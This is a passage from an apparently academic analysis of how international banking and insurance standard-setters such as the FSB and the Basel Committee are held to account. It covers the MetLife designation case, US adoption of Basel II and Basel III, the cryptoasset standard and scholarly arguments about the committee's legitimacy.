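The fullest test of indirect review so far came from insurance. On 18 July 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) named nine insurers whose failure, in its view, would significantly disrupt the global financial system. Three of them, AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial, were American. The IAIS, the insurance supervisors' network, had designed the scoring method and published it the same day. An insurer's size counted for 5% of the score and its activities outside insurance for 45%.

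The lawyer Eugene Scalia told the US Senate's banking committee two years later that the companies did not learn their scores in advance, could not correct errors and could not contest the result in court (*Statement of Eugene Scalia*, 2015). Yet the FSB had announced that tighter supervision and higher capital "will apply" to them. The FSB was technically easier to sue than the Basel Committee, because it had become a Swiss association six months before the list came out. But Swiss law gives the right to contest an association's decisions to its members, and insurers are not members of the FSB.

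Only national regulators could make those measures binding. In the United States the decision belonged to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that the Dodd-Frank Act created. It can put a financial company that is not a bank under the Fed's supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated four companies:

| Company | On the FSB's first list? | US designation | How the designation ended |
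|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Yes | 8 July 2013 | Council withdrew it, 2017 |
| GE Capital | No, not an insurer | 8 July 2013 | Council withdrew it, 2016 |
| Prudential Financial | Yes | 19 September 2013 | Council withdrew it, 2018 |
| MetLife | Yes | 18 December 2014 | Court cancelled it, 2016 |

Critics claimed that the outcome for the insurers had been settled abroad. The Treasury, the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission sat on both the FSB and the council. Nine of the council's ten voting members supported MetLife's designation. The designation needed seven votes, so it would have failed without the votes of those three agencies.

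Roy Woodall, the council's insurance expert, cast the only vote against the designation. He wrote that it "should come as no surprise to anyone", because a refusal would have looked like breaking commitments already made within the G20. In an earlier dissent on Prudential, he had written that the FSB's declaration had "overtaken" the council's own process. Scalia objected on legal grounds that an official who has already concluded that a company's failure would disrupt the world economy can hardly keep an open mind about whether it would threaten the American one.

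Scalia, who had represented MetLife but testified in a personal capacity, conceded that there was no record of what the American members had done at the FSB. The hearing record, the Senate Banking Committee's *The Role of the Financial Stability Board in the U.S. Regulatory Framework* (2016), also includes a defence of the FSB by Adam Posen, who ran an economics think tank. Posen said that foreigners mostly complained that the United States had too much power in the FSB. He agreed that the FSB was wrong about insurers, but blamed a lack of American insurance expertise in its discussions. The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, recalled that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew had denied that the FSB could designate an American firm, but had been unable to name a case in which the council had decided differently from the FSB.

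The dates don't fit the simplest version of the charge. The council designated AIG ten days before the global list appeared. On 16 July 2013, two days before the list, it told MetLife that the company had reached the final stage of the American process. This does not prove that the council decided independently, because the same agencies were working on both decisions at once. But those agencies are at least as likely to have taken an American view to the FSB as to have adopted a foreign one from it.

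The American process gave MetLife far more opportunity to make its case. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) recorded that the company met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council designated MetLife anyway. The company sued, and Collyer cancelled the designation on 30 March 2016.

Her first ground was that the council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The guidance treated a company's debts, its need for ready cash and its existing regulation as signs of how vulnerable it was to distress. The council instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and looked only at the consequences. The guidance also defined a threat as something severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy, but the council never estimated the losses. It added up others' exposure to MetLife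 and refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral. By that method, a lender owed $10 billion and holding $9 billion of collateral counts as having $10 billion at risk.

Collyer's other ground was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The council argued that Dodd-Frank did not require it to, and that the Fed had not yet written the rules that would impose the cost. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power plants, which held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must consider cost. This ground is more debatable, because Dodd-Frank refers to appropriate "risk-related" factors, but Collyer reasoned that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken an insurer. The government planned to appeal, as Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*, but dropped the case in 2018 under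 a new administration.

The court did not address the FSB's list in its opinion, so it never answered the charge that the outcome was settled abroad. The judgment also had no effect on the list. The FSB named MetLife again in November 2016, eight months after the company won.

The FSB stopped updating its global list of systemically important insurers after 2016 and formally discontinued it in December 2022. The IAIS (2022) said in a press release that the reason was a newer framework that dealt with systemic risk more effectively. That framework monitors risky activities across the whole industry as well as individual insurers. American insurers had long asked for a focus on activities. By 2022 no American insurer was still designated at home, so the list had lost much of its practical force, but the FSB did not give this as a reason.

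The FSB (2025) confirmed the decision in November 2025 and kept the right to declare publicly that an individual insurer is systemically important. It also publishes a list of insurers for which national authorities plan how to handle a failure. AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial were all on the first list, according to Investment Executive. National authorities now choose the insurers and report them to the FSB.

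MetLife's victory shows that a court can undo the effect of an international decision in one country without examining the international decision itself. The victory depended on conditions that a Basel standard seldom meets. The council had made a separate decision about a named company, and a judge could check it against guidance the council had published. A capital rule, by contrast, covers a whole industry, and the regulator can explain it in general terms.

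A win on such grounds may not last, either. The council added a cost test and an assessment of vulnerability to its guidance in 2019, then removed both in 2023. By April 2026 it had proposed changing the guidance again, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The result was also not necessarily good for the public. When the council released Prudential, the last of the four, Dennis Kelleher of the campaign group Better Markets predicted in American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label* that the next crash would come sooner and be worse.

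### The networks' reviews of themselves

Courts examine a national agency's reasons, while peer reviewers and national auditors examine what countries and their agencies do. Outsiders depend largely on the networks' own evaluations to judge whether a standard itself works.

The Basel Committee published its main evaluation of Basel III in December 2022. The committee commissioned the study, and a task force of its own members wrote it. The study found that banks had become more resilient and found no considerable evidence of harm to lending. It led to no change in the standards. Two years earlier, the governors and heads of supervision had announced that any further adjustments to Basel III would be limited, so the evaluators had little room to recommend large ones.

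Another of the committee's studies, on the pandemic, found signs that some banks were reluctant to use their capital buffers, which they are supposed to draw on in bad times. That is a fairly serious defect, but the committee did not change the buffers' design.

The FSB has had a formal framework for evaluations since 2017. It chooses the topics, often with the G20's priorities in mind, and officials from member institutions write the reports. Academic advisers help, and the public can comment on drafts. This process is more open than the Basel Committee's, but the FSB still approves the final reports.

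At least one of these evaluations helped change a Basel standard. After the financial crisis, the G20 wanted more derivatives trades to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay if one side defaults. Smaller firms need a bank to give them access. But the Basel leverage ratio made banks hold capital against these trades without fully counting the collateral that clients had posted, which made the service expensive. A 2018 evaluation by the FSB, the Basel Committee and two other standard-setters found that this discouraged banks from offering it. Banks lobbied for a change, and in June 2019 the Basel Committee sensibly revised the standard to count the collateral.

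The committee has also tightened a standard after studying its effects. Its researchers documented window dressing by large banks before it proposed the rules it completed this October. Self-evaluation can therefore change a standard, mainly when evaluators find a specific technical fault. They are less likely to find that the whole approach was wrong, because their own institutions agreed to it. The end of the insurer list is a partial exception. The FSB abandoned a whole policy, but it did so in consultation with the IAIS, which had designed both the scoring method and the framework that replaced it.

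In 2025 the FSB also began to review how it monitors whether members carry out agreed reforms. It gave the job to Randal Quarles, who chaired the board from 2018 to 2021. Quarles knows the system well and no longer holds office in it, which gives him some distance. But the review is about how countries implement the standards, and full implementation does not show that a standard is good.

Some treaty organisations are subject to more independent review. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, hears complaints from people who believe a bank project has harmed them. The International Monetary Fund has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. In 2011 the office reported on why the fund had failed to warn of the financial crisis, and put much of the blame on groupthink among the fund's staff. The Basel Committee has published no comparable inquiry into how it came to agree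 Basel II.

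## What happens when a country refuses?

The United States pressed as hard as any country for Basel II, then adopted it late and only in part. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*, finds this puzzling because a country powerful enough to shape a standard should have the least trouble complying with it. Large members have since delayed or trimmed other agreements too.

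### Basel II in the United States

From 1998 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that the Basel I rules had fallen behind the business of the largest banks. Congress gave American negotiators no mandate to replace them. It held its first hearing on the new accord in February 2003, almost four years after the Basel Committee's first draft. That November the House Financial Services Committee sent the regulators a 13-page letter demanding that Congress review the accord before it was final. The Basel Committee published it in June 2004, and Congress never voted on it.

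By then US regulators had decided that only about a dozen large banks, with roughly two-thirds of the country's bank assets, would have to adopt Basel II. They would use its most advanced version, which relied on their own models, while the other 7,000 or so banks would stay on Basel I. Small banks soon saw that this could put them at a disadvantage. Under Basel I, a $200,000 mortgage had a risk weight of 50%, so a community bank needed $8,000 of capital for it. If a large competitor's model gave the same mortgage a weight of 20%, the competitor needed only $3,200 and could charge the borrower less.

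In the regulators' trial calculation, large banks' minimum capital fell by about 15%. Critics could now cite that figure, and the result also divided the regulators. Sheila Bair, who in 2006 became chair of the FDIC, the agency that pays depositors when a bank fails, warned that the accord would leave large banks with too little capital, but the Fed wanted to go ahead with it.

At congressional hearings in 2005 and 2006, associations of small banks complained of unfair competition. They had far more influence in Washington than in Basel. Quaglia points out that many House districts have small banks, while large banks are concentrated in a few states. Members of both parties introduced a bill to make the agencies agree on a single position before negotiating in Basel. The bill failed, but the agencies could see how unpopular the accord had become.

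In September 2006 the US banking agencies formally proposed a version of Basel II with extra safeguards. Citigroup, JPMorgan, Wachovia and Washington Mutual jointly objected that it was inconsistent with Basel II and would give foreign banks an advantage. The agencies finished the rule in December 2007. It limited how far a bank's capital could fall in the first years and kept the leverage ratio, an older American requirement.

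Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of assets, and its models cut its risk-weighted assets from $600 billion to $400 billion. With an 8% requirement, the capital it needs falls from $48 billion to $32 billion. But in the United States, the leverage ratio also required a bank to hold capital worth 5% of its total assets to count as well capitalised. This bank would have needed $50 billion with or without the models. Most European banks faced no such limit.

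American banks were still preparing for Basel II when the financial crisis came, and regulators did not let any of them use their own models to set these requirements until 2014. The delay probably did some good, because it kept large banks from running down their capital just before they needed it. But it protected only the firms that bank regulators supervised. The Securities and Exchange Commission had let the biggest investment banks use Basel II methods, and Bear Stearns reported a healthy capital ratio until shortly before it ran out of cash in March 2008.

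Although US regulators already had the legal power to adopt Basel II, they faced years of hostile questioning and had to make substantial changes. Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued in *US Implementation of Basel II* that this is hard to reconcile with many scholars' suspicion that networks like the Basel Committee escaped democratic control. Verdier concluded that a vigorous domestic process strengthens legislators' control over regulators and makes regulators respond to people at home. But it leaves out banks, companies and consumers in other countries, and may harm them. It also causes delay and can make the standards less uniform.

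This case is good evidence of a real domestic check, but Congress had unusual help from a regulator that disagreed in public and a published study that showed what the accord would do. If the agencies had agreed in public and the figures had remained confidential, legislators would have had much less information to act on.

### American versions of the final Basel III standards

The committee wanted members to apply the final Basel III standards from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The US agencies published their first proposal on 27 July 2023 and estimated that it would raise capital requirements by 16% across the affected banks. In a comment letter to the Fed, Zaring (2026), a law professor at the Wharton School, compared this with increases of 10% in the EU and 3% in the UK.

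The proposal was stricter than the international text in several places. It set higher weights for home loans than European or British rules, and it left out Basel's lower weight for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. It also limited the lower 65% weight for sound companies to those with publicly traded securities. The Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said that it "exceeds what is required by the Basel agreement".

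A country can set stricter rules than Basel's without refusing the standards, because the charter treats them as minimums. Opponents of stricter rules still treated them as maximums. Large banks led the campaign and paid for television advertisements during football games. Housing and civil rights groups objected to the mortgage risk weights, and members of both parties in Congress raised concerns.

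In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced a plan to cut the increase to 9% for the largest banks, but the agencies never formally proposed it. Barr gave up that post in February 2025. His successor, Michelle Bowman, had voted against the 2023 proposal.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies withdrew their 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains. This time capital requirements would fall by about 5%, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

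| Date | American plan | Estimated change in required capital | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First proposal | +16% overall, about +19% for the largest banks | Withdrawn |
| September 2024 | Barr's revision | +9% for the largest banks | Never formally proposed |
| March 2026 | New proposal | About −5% | Fed vote expected in December 2026 |

The 2023 and 2026 proposals were both draft rules to implement the same 2017 agreement. For a group of banks that now needs $100 billion of capital, the 2023 proposal would have raised the requirement to about $116 billion, and the 2026 one would lower it to about $95 billion.

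Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The March proposal set no compliance deadline. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, warned that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start work.

### Does the new American version comply?

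Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, voted against the March proposal and called it a material departure from Basel III. He cited its treatment of securitisation and the absence of the output floor that the Americans had pressed hard for in Basel.

Zaring replies that the floor exists to limit the savings from banks' own models, and that the proposal would remove nearly all of those models. The Basel text lets a country comply by using only the standardised methods. This defence works for most banks, but large banks could still use models, mainly for trading risk. If trading accounts for 20% of a bank's standardised risk-weighted assets and its models halve that part, the total drops only to 90% of the standardised figure, which is above the 72.5% floor. If trading accounts for 60%, models that cut that part by more than about 46% would take the total below the floor. Omitting the floor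 could therefore matter for a firm that mostly trades.

Barr has a stronger case on securitisation. The Basel formula makes banks hold extra capital against securitised loans because the packaging adds risks. If the loans would need $8 million of capital on a bank's books, all the slices of the security together need roughly $16 million. Deals that pass tests of simplicity and transparency need about $12 million. The American proposal would apply the lower requirement to securitisations generally. Zaring describes this as an adjustment to American conditions and notes that the EU has proposed its own reductions. But the EU's proposal doesn't show that the American one complies, since they could both depart from the standard. Securitisation was already one of the parts of the American rules that the committee's assessors graded poorly in 2014.

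### Waiting for the Americans

The EU applied most of the package, including the output floor, from January 2025 without waiting for the United States. It delayed the rules on trading risk, where European banks compete most directly with Wall Street banks. The European Commission moved to postpone these rules by a year in July 2024 and by another year in June 2025, to January 2027. Both times it cited uncertainty about what other major jurisdictions would do. In January 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its whole package by a year, also to January 2027, because it was unclear when the United States would implement its rules.

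The American delay gave governments whose own banks wanted more time a convenient reason to postpone the rules. Still, the EU's choice of which rules to postpone suggests it really was worried about competition. If it had only wanted to spare its banks, it would have postponed the output floor, which costs several of them much more than the rules it did postpone.

Some members went ahead. Switzerland brought in the full package, including the trading rules, in January 2025. Canada had started in 2023 and was raising its output floor in steps, but in February 2025 its supervisor halted the increases at 67.5% until further notice because it did not know what other countries would do. A Canadian bank with €100 billion of standardised risk-weighted assets therefore has a floor of €67.5 billion instead of €72.5 billion.

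The governors and heads of supervision met on 9 March 2026 and asked every member to implement the standards fully and consistently "as soon as possible". The Basel Committee said the remaining jurisdictions had told the group their plans. Ten days after the meeting, the American agencies, which have seats in the group, published a proposal without the output floor.

Zaring expects other jurisdictions to converge on the American rules once the Fed adopts them, because what a Basel standard means in practice depends on what countries do in return for each other's compliance. He gives this as a reason to adopt the proposal. But if he is right, the standard in practice will be the version the Americans wrote for themselves in 2026, and a country that faithfully copied the 2017 text will have stricter rules than the agreement's most powerful members.

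### The cryptoasset standard

Delays to Basel III changed when and how countries applied the standard, but not its text. Refusal by a few members has led the Committee to reconsider the text of its cryptoasset standard.

The committee finished its first standard on banks' cryptoassets in December 2022. Finextra's *Basel Committee approves disclosure framework and capital standard for banks cryptoasset exposures* reported that it later revised the standard and set a new start date of 1 January 2026. Banks must fund assets in the category with the 1,250% weight entirely with capital. This category includes bitcoin and, more controversially, most stablecoins on public blockchains. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. A bank that held $100 million of a stablecoin in this category would need $100 million of capital, even if the issuer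 backed it fully with Treasury bills.

In July 2025 the United States passed a law to regulate stablecoins and encourage their use, which made the standard seem to conflict sharply with American policy. The Financial Times reported in November that the United States and the UK had both declined to apply the standard as written. Erik Thedéen, the committee's chair, told the paper that the treatment might need to change. Singapore had already postponed its version until 2027 at the earliest, while Hong Kong kept to the January date. The EU applies the full risk weight to assets such as bitcoin under temporary rules.

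The committee met in Mexico City on 18 and 19 November 2025, six weeks before the standard was due to start. It agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard "given recent cryptoasset market developments" (Basel Committee, 2025). It did not mention in its statement that any member had declined to apply the standard. The governors and heads of supervision endorsed the review the following March. The committee promised an update before the end of 2026, but had still announced no changes after its September meeting.

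There is a reasonable argument for reopening the standard, since the committee wrote it when stablecoins were smaller and mostly unregulated, and a token backed by Treasury bills is plainly less risky than bitcoin. But the committee knew this when it revised the text in 2024 and still kept the strict treatment of public blockchains. By late 2025, mainly the policy of its most powerful member had changed. Countries that prepared in good faith for January 2026 now have rules that the committee may soon replace.

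### Leaving the climate network

The American agencies refused in another way in early 2025, by leaving the Network for Greening the Financial System, a climate-risk group that central banks and supervisors founded in Paris in 2017 to share methods. The network had 149 members by January 2026. According to GAO's *International Collaboration* (2026), the Fed joined in 2020, the Comptroller's office in 2021 and the FDIC in 2022. They sent staff to working groups, answered surveys and commented on drafts, but paid no money.

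Officials told GAO that they shared limited information, gave the network no confidential supervisory data and did not adopt its recommendations. The network still had some influence. When the Fed asked six large banks to model climate risks in 2023, it used scenarios the network had developed.

The agencies gave similar reasons for leaving. They said that their priorities had changed, that the network was moving into broader environmental questions, and that membership no longer fitted their duty to keep banks safe and sound. In their applications a few years earlier, they had argued that climate risk was part of that duty. No statute had changed since then, but the agencies' leadership was changing along with the government.

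Leaving had few consequences for the agencies. The network publishes advice and sets no standards, so it could not enforce rules against them or grade their compliance, and it continued its work without them. The agencies did lose their say in that work. A climate organisation told GAO that membership had let the Americans influence the global discussion, while a representative of small banks thought European members dominated it anyway.

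The network's records remained confidential after the departure, since its charter protects them unless a law compels disclosure. The FDIC treated some documents that GAO requested as confidential to the network and provided summaries instead. GAO judged the summaries sufficient for its purposes, but Congress's auditor had to rely on the FDIC's account of documents from a network the FDIC had left.

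### Why agreements come apart at home

Quaglia argues that countries refuse a standard because the people who influence it abroad are not the same people who influence the law at home. Elected officials leave the international talks to regulators, and big international banks follow the talks far more closely than small banks or companies outside finance do. When the standard has to be written into domestic rules, its costs become visible, and the groups that missed the talks turn to politicians they already know.

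The first Basel III package, agreed in 2010, fits this account in both Europe and the United States. The main association of US community banks gathered more than 14,000 signatures on a petition to exempt them from the rules. More than 50 senators from both parties wrote to the regulators about the rules' effect on small banks. The final US rule of 2013 gave those banks some relief, including on home loans, while the largest banks faced tougher requirements than Basel's.

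Continental European banks wanted the committee to keep counting certain mixtures of debt and shares as capital, and to set lower risk weights for loans to smaller companies. Germany's parliament was one of the few to take up the issue while the talks were still open, in May 2010. The banks lost most of these points in Basel, but won some of them in the EU law after allying with business associations, which warned that companies would lose credit.

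No such alliance formed when the EU adopted Basel II. European lawmakers applied the accord to all banks, and small ones could use a simpler version of the model-based method. A study for the Commission projected changes in capital ranging from a 3% fall to a 2% rise. Small banks had so little to gain or lose that they had no strong reason to fight the law, which the EU passed in June 2006.

The American fight over the final Basel III standards fits Quaglia's theory less well. The largest banks led it, although the theory says they should do best in the international talks and have the least need to resist afterwards. They resisted partly because they objected to American additions to the Basel text. Like small banks before them, they found allies, in this case homebuyers, small businesses and members of Congress. Large banks can evidently seek influence both in the international talks and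 through alliances at home, which small banks cannot.

A legislature that dislikes these results could take back the power it has in effect delegated. The EU had reason to try after the financial crisis because its companies rely heavily on bank loans, the Basel rules had failed, and its market is large enough for it to write its own rules. Quaglia (2022), in *The non-reversal of delegation in international standard-setting in finance*, asks why it didn't try.

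Her first reason is that Europeans already have more than their share of seats. Officials from the United States and emerging economies complained to her about this, and a senior European regulator agreed that there were "too many Europeans" in such bodies. The EU had little to gain from attacking an arrangement that usually served it well.

Her other reason is that Europe's own supervisors sit on the committee and defend it. They value the cooperation and the independence it gives them from politicians. One person she interviewed called the committee the "trade union" of banking supervisors. When banks complained that Basel III would hurt the economy, European supervisors answered that their own analysis showed no such harm. Large banks also objected to particular rules but never to the committee, because common standards save them money when they operate across borders.

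European politicians therefore kept the committee and used weaker controls, mainly resolutions and requests for information. They then changed or delayed the committee's rules when these reached the EU. Partial compliance lets a parliament satisfy voters and banks at home without giving up its regulators' seats in Basel, which may be why the EU has preferred it to leaving.

### Whom refusal serves

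A country's refusal can be part of holding its regulators to account in Bovens's sense. In the Basel II case, American regulators had to explain themselves to Congress, its members judged their explanation, and the regulators lost part of the deal they had negotiated. No one imposed a comparable consequence through the committee's own reporting line.

A country's refusal serves whoever has influence at home, and their interests may differ from the public's. Domestic pressure kept American banks' capital from falling in 2006 and 2007, but in 2026 it is about to help reduce that capital. Small banks pushed hardest the first time and large banks the second, both to protect their own position. Depositors and taxpayers, who bear much of the loss when a bank fails, benefited the first time largely by luck.

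A country's refusal has more effect when its market is large. When the United States delayed implementation, the EU and the UK changed their own timetables. When the United States and the UK rejected the cryptoasset standard, the Basel Committee began to reconsider it. If Kenya rejected the same standard, the committee would do nothing, and foreign lenders might offer Kenyan banks worse terms. Committee membership gives a smaller country only limited help. Canada has a seat, and its central bank governor chairs the group that oversees the committee, yet its supervisor could only pause and see what larger countries did.

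Some of the burden falls on people with no say in the decision. Swiss banks have had to meet the new trading rules since 2025, while competitors in New York, London and Frankfurt have not. British banks have repeatedly prepared for start dates that their regulator then moved. If a large American bank holds less capital, foreign banks that lend to it bear more risk, and so do their depositors. They are the outsiders Verdier had in mind. They can't vote for members of Congress, and congressional committees have no duty to hear them.

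## Do the networks need more accountability than they have?

Scholars have argued for more than twenty years about whether weak accountability makes the Basel Committee illegitimate. Nearly all accept that bank supervisors have to cooperate, but they disagree about who should be able to question the supervisors' agreements and whether more questioning would produce better standards.

### A club that writes rules for the world

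In April 2003, the lawyer Kern Alexander made the critics' case in *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, a paper for a meeting of the G24, a group of developing countries. Alexander (2003) conceded that the committee may once have suited the rich countries that created it, but argued that its standards had become global and "increasingly obligatory", while most of the countries under pressure to adopt them had no part in the decisions. Alexander thought that excluding these countries also made the standards worse.

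Alexander cited experts who had found Basel II, then still a draft, too complex, unfair to small banks and procyclical, meaning that it would amplify booms and recessions. Basel II let banks base risk weights on their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates rise in a recession. A bank with €100 billion of loans at an average weight of 50% needs €4 billion of capital. If the average weight rises to 70%, it needs €5.6 billion, just when losses are reducing its capital. The easiest way to meet the requirement is to lend less, which deepens the recession.

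*Global Financial Governance and Banking Regulation*, which Alexander wrote after the financial crisis, argues that Basel II required too little capital and failed to address the risk of banks running out of cash. It attributes these flaws partly to the Basel Committee's closed way of working, in which large banks were the only outside interest group with real influence. In Alexander's view, including more countries and interest groups could have softened the worst of the crisis.

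Alexander is right about the pressure to adopt some standards but overstates it for others. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* reports that most countries outside the committee have implemented Basel II and III in a shallow and highly selective way, largely because the standards are complex. China and India, which were outside the committee when Basel II appeared, declined its capital rules and kept to Basel I, and neither lost its place in world banking. Countries that need loans have less choice about the committee's *Core Principles*. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, found more than 30 letters to the International Monetary Fund in which a government promised to comply better with the principles as a condition of borrowing.

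It is harder to show that wider membership would have produced better rules, because the committee had already heard some of the main objections from people without a seat. In May 2001 Jón Daníelsson and colleagues, including Charles Goodhart, sent it *An Academic Response to Basel II*, which warned that the proposals were procyclical and relied on risk models that would fail in a crisis. In 2002 the committee made its formula somewhat less sensitive to rising defaults but kept the general design.

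Developing countries mostly complained that the rules were too complicated for their banks and supervisors. This was fair, but the crisis began in the United States and Europe, and seats on the committee for Kenya or Peru probably would not have made American and European banks hold more capital. The more obvious fault is that the committee received a good warning and did not have to explain why it rejected most of it.

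### Who pays for safer banks

Critics also object to leaving capital requirements to experts because setting them helps some people at the expense of others. The committee itself estimated, in its 2010 study of the long-term economic impact of stronger requirements, that raising the capital ratio by one percentage point would add about 0.13 percentage points to the interest rate on loans and lower national output by about 0.09%.

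The benefit depends on how much damage a banking crisis does, and the study found very different answers. Suppose that extra capital makes a crisis one percentage point less likely in any given year:

| How long the damage lasts | Total loss from one crisis, as a share of a year's output | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The economy recovers fully | 19% | 0.19% |
| Middle estimate | 63% | 0.63% |
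| Much of the loss is permanent | 158% | 1.58% |

Better research could narrow this range, but it can't settle how much interest a small company should pay now to reduce the chance that taxpayers have to rescue a bank in ten years. Even Barr and Miller, who defend the committee, say it would be a mistake to see its decisions as "value-neutral".

Legislatures do hand choices of this kind to experts. Central banks set interest rates, for example, which also helps some people and hurts others. But a central bank usually has a target, such as 2% inflation, and anyone can check every month whether the bank is meeting it. Nobody has given the Basel Committee a target for the frequency of bank failures or the cost of credit.

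### The defence: several weak checks add up

Barr and Miller accept that the Basel Committee looks like a secretive club, but argue that critics should judge the whole process, from the first draft to the final national rules. Their evidence comes mostly from Basel II. The committee published three full drafts, put the comment letters online and ran four studies of the likely effects, with data from more than 350 banks in over 40 countries. It then changed several rules, including those on loans to small businesses.

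National procedures added another check. In August 2003 the American regulators asked for public comment on how to apply Basel II at home and what position to take in the remaining talks. More than 25 community organisations replied, whereas only one of the 259 letters sent to the committee's own consultation in 2001 came from a community group. The organisations worried about banks' investments in funds for poor neighbourhoods, because Basel II set high risk weights for shares. The American rule of 2007 gave these investments a weight of 100%, against 400% for most unlisted shares. With required capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, a bank needed $80,000 of capital for a $1 million stake instead of $320,000.

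According to Barr and Miller, the two levels also helped each other. Information from Basel let Americans write better comments at home. The American agencies quarrelled in public, so outsiders saw parts of the negotiations that they would not have seen with a single national regulator.

Barr and Miller concede that congressional hearings are a weak control, partly because Congress can't threaten the agencies' budgets, since the Fed is funded by interest from its securities and the Comptroller's office by fees from banks. Neither Congress nor the president had chosen a lead agency, so the negotiators "speak for themselves, not the United States". Barr and Miller also accept that the case for light procedures weakens once the IMF and the World Bank make a voluntary standard a condition of lending, and that developing countries could then rightly demand a part in the committee itself. Alexander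 had made a similar argument.

The article appeared in 2006, about a year before the financial crisis began. Gallagher (2021), in *Global administrative law*, asked whether the procedures described in the 2006 article had proved effective and whether the committee could still serve as a model. Barr (2014), who had worked on financial reform at the US Treasury after the article appeared, had already written in *Who's in Charge of Global Finance?* that the pre-crisis rules "failed substantively, and overwhelmingly" despite the efforts to make standard-setters more accountable.

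This failure weakens the defence's appeal to consultation more than its appeal to domestic process. The committee's consultation on Basel II was the most open it had held, yet it still produced a poor standard. The domestic process in the United States kept that standard away from American banks until after the crisis. Consultation alone seems a weak safeguard when most of the letters come from firms the rule will affect, while a legislature and a dissenting regulator can do much more.

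### Can experts protect the public from lobbies?

Another defence is that distance from voters can serve democracy. In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue that international institutions can improve even a well-functioning democracy by restraining special interests, protecting individual rights and improving public debate. Trade is one of their main examples. A tariff on steel gives a few steelmakers a large benefit and costs each car buyer a little, so the steelmakers lobby hard and the buyers hardly notice. A government that has promised other countries to keep tariffs low can more easily refuse the steelmakers.

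Similarly, a few large banks gain a lot from a lower capital requirement, while the cost is spread across many taxpayers and depositors. Banks can also tell each government that a strict rule will send business abroad, and a common minimum weakens that threat. The output floor fits this account, since European supervisors accepted this limit even though several of their biggest banks opposed it.

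Basel II doesn't fit, because the experts would have let the biggest American banks hold less capital, and domestic politics helped to stop it. Bank regulation also differs from trade in who lobbies. Exporters want open markets and will fight a protected industry, but hardly any industry gains when all banks have to hold more capital. Supervisors who want to be strict therefore have few organised allies, except after a crisis.

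In *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, a reply to the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi, Keohane and colleagues defend their argument that limits on popular participation can make a political system more representative. But they also say that the effects depend on the institution, the subject and domestic politics. By that test, insulating the Basel Committee from voters helps the public only if the committee is also insulated from banks, and its confidentiality has kept out voters much more effectively than banks.

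### A more mixed assessment

The legal scholar Maziar Peihani takes a position between the critics and the defenders in a 2014 doctoral thesis, *Basel committee on banking supervision*. Peihani judges the committee by the principles of reasoned decisions, transparency and accountability. Peihani examines whether the committee gives reasons, whether outsiders can follow its procedures, how it consults the public, who monitors its performance and whether it corrected the failures behind the crisis.

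Peihani finds that the Basel Committee has gradually become more legitimate but still has considerable faults. It discloses too little about its deliberations, its consultations underrepresent people without a business interest or much money, and nobody meaningfully oversees its policies. Peihani also thought the post-crisis reforms were inadequate and diluted. That criticism predates the final Basel III standards, which partly addressed it by limiting banks' models. The other criticisms still largely apply.

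Gonzalez-Watty (2016), in *The Quest for Accountability in Transnational Regulatory Networks*, looked for accountability in the financial press rather than in formal procedures. The thesis traces five disputes in which critics demanded an explanation from the Basel Committee and pressed for consequences, including one over loans to smaller companies and another over the slow timetable for Basel III. It argues that critics must use the technical language that bankers and supervisors share. After the financial crisis, the American website "Occupy the Boardroom" collected more than 8,000 letters from the public. Many described hardship, but the letters seldom identified a rule that a supervisor could change.

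Informal pressure of this kind probably influences the committee. But as Gonzalez-Watty concedes, it may lack legitimacy, because no state or international organisation has authorised the critics to demand an answer. It also favours people who already know the subject, many of whom work for banks.

### The record on results

The record before 2008 gives little support to the argument that the committee's standards work well enough for its weak procedures to matter less. Basel II deserves only part of the blame, but the committee had also written its predecessor, Basel I. Many large banks, including all the American ones, were still under Basel I when the crisis began, and regulators abandoned Basel II before fully implementing it, as Lall points out.

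Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, was one of the few banks to use Basel II early. At the end of June 2007 its regulator let it calculate risk weights with its own models, which sharply reduced the weights on its mortgages. In July the bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend. In September it could no longer borrow enough in the markets, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. It failed because it lacked cash more than because it lacked capital, and Basel II set no minimum for cash or easily sold assets.

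In 2010 the Basel Committee recalculated large banks' capital ratios for the end of 2009 as if Basel III were already in force. It looked at common equity (shareholders' money and retained profits), the best kind of capital for absorbing losses. The average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets fell by nearly half, from 11.1% to 5.7%, because the new rules excluded some doubtful items from capital and raised many risk weights.

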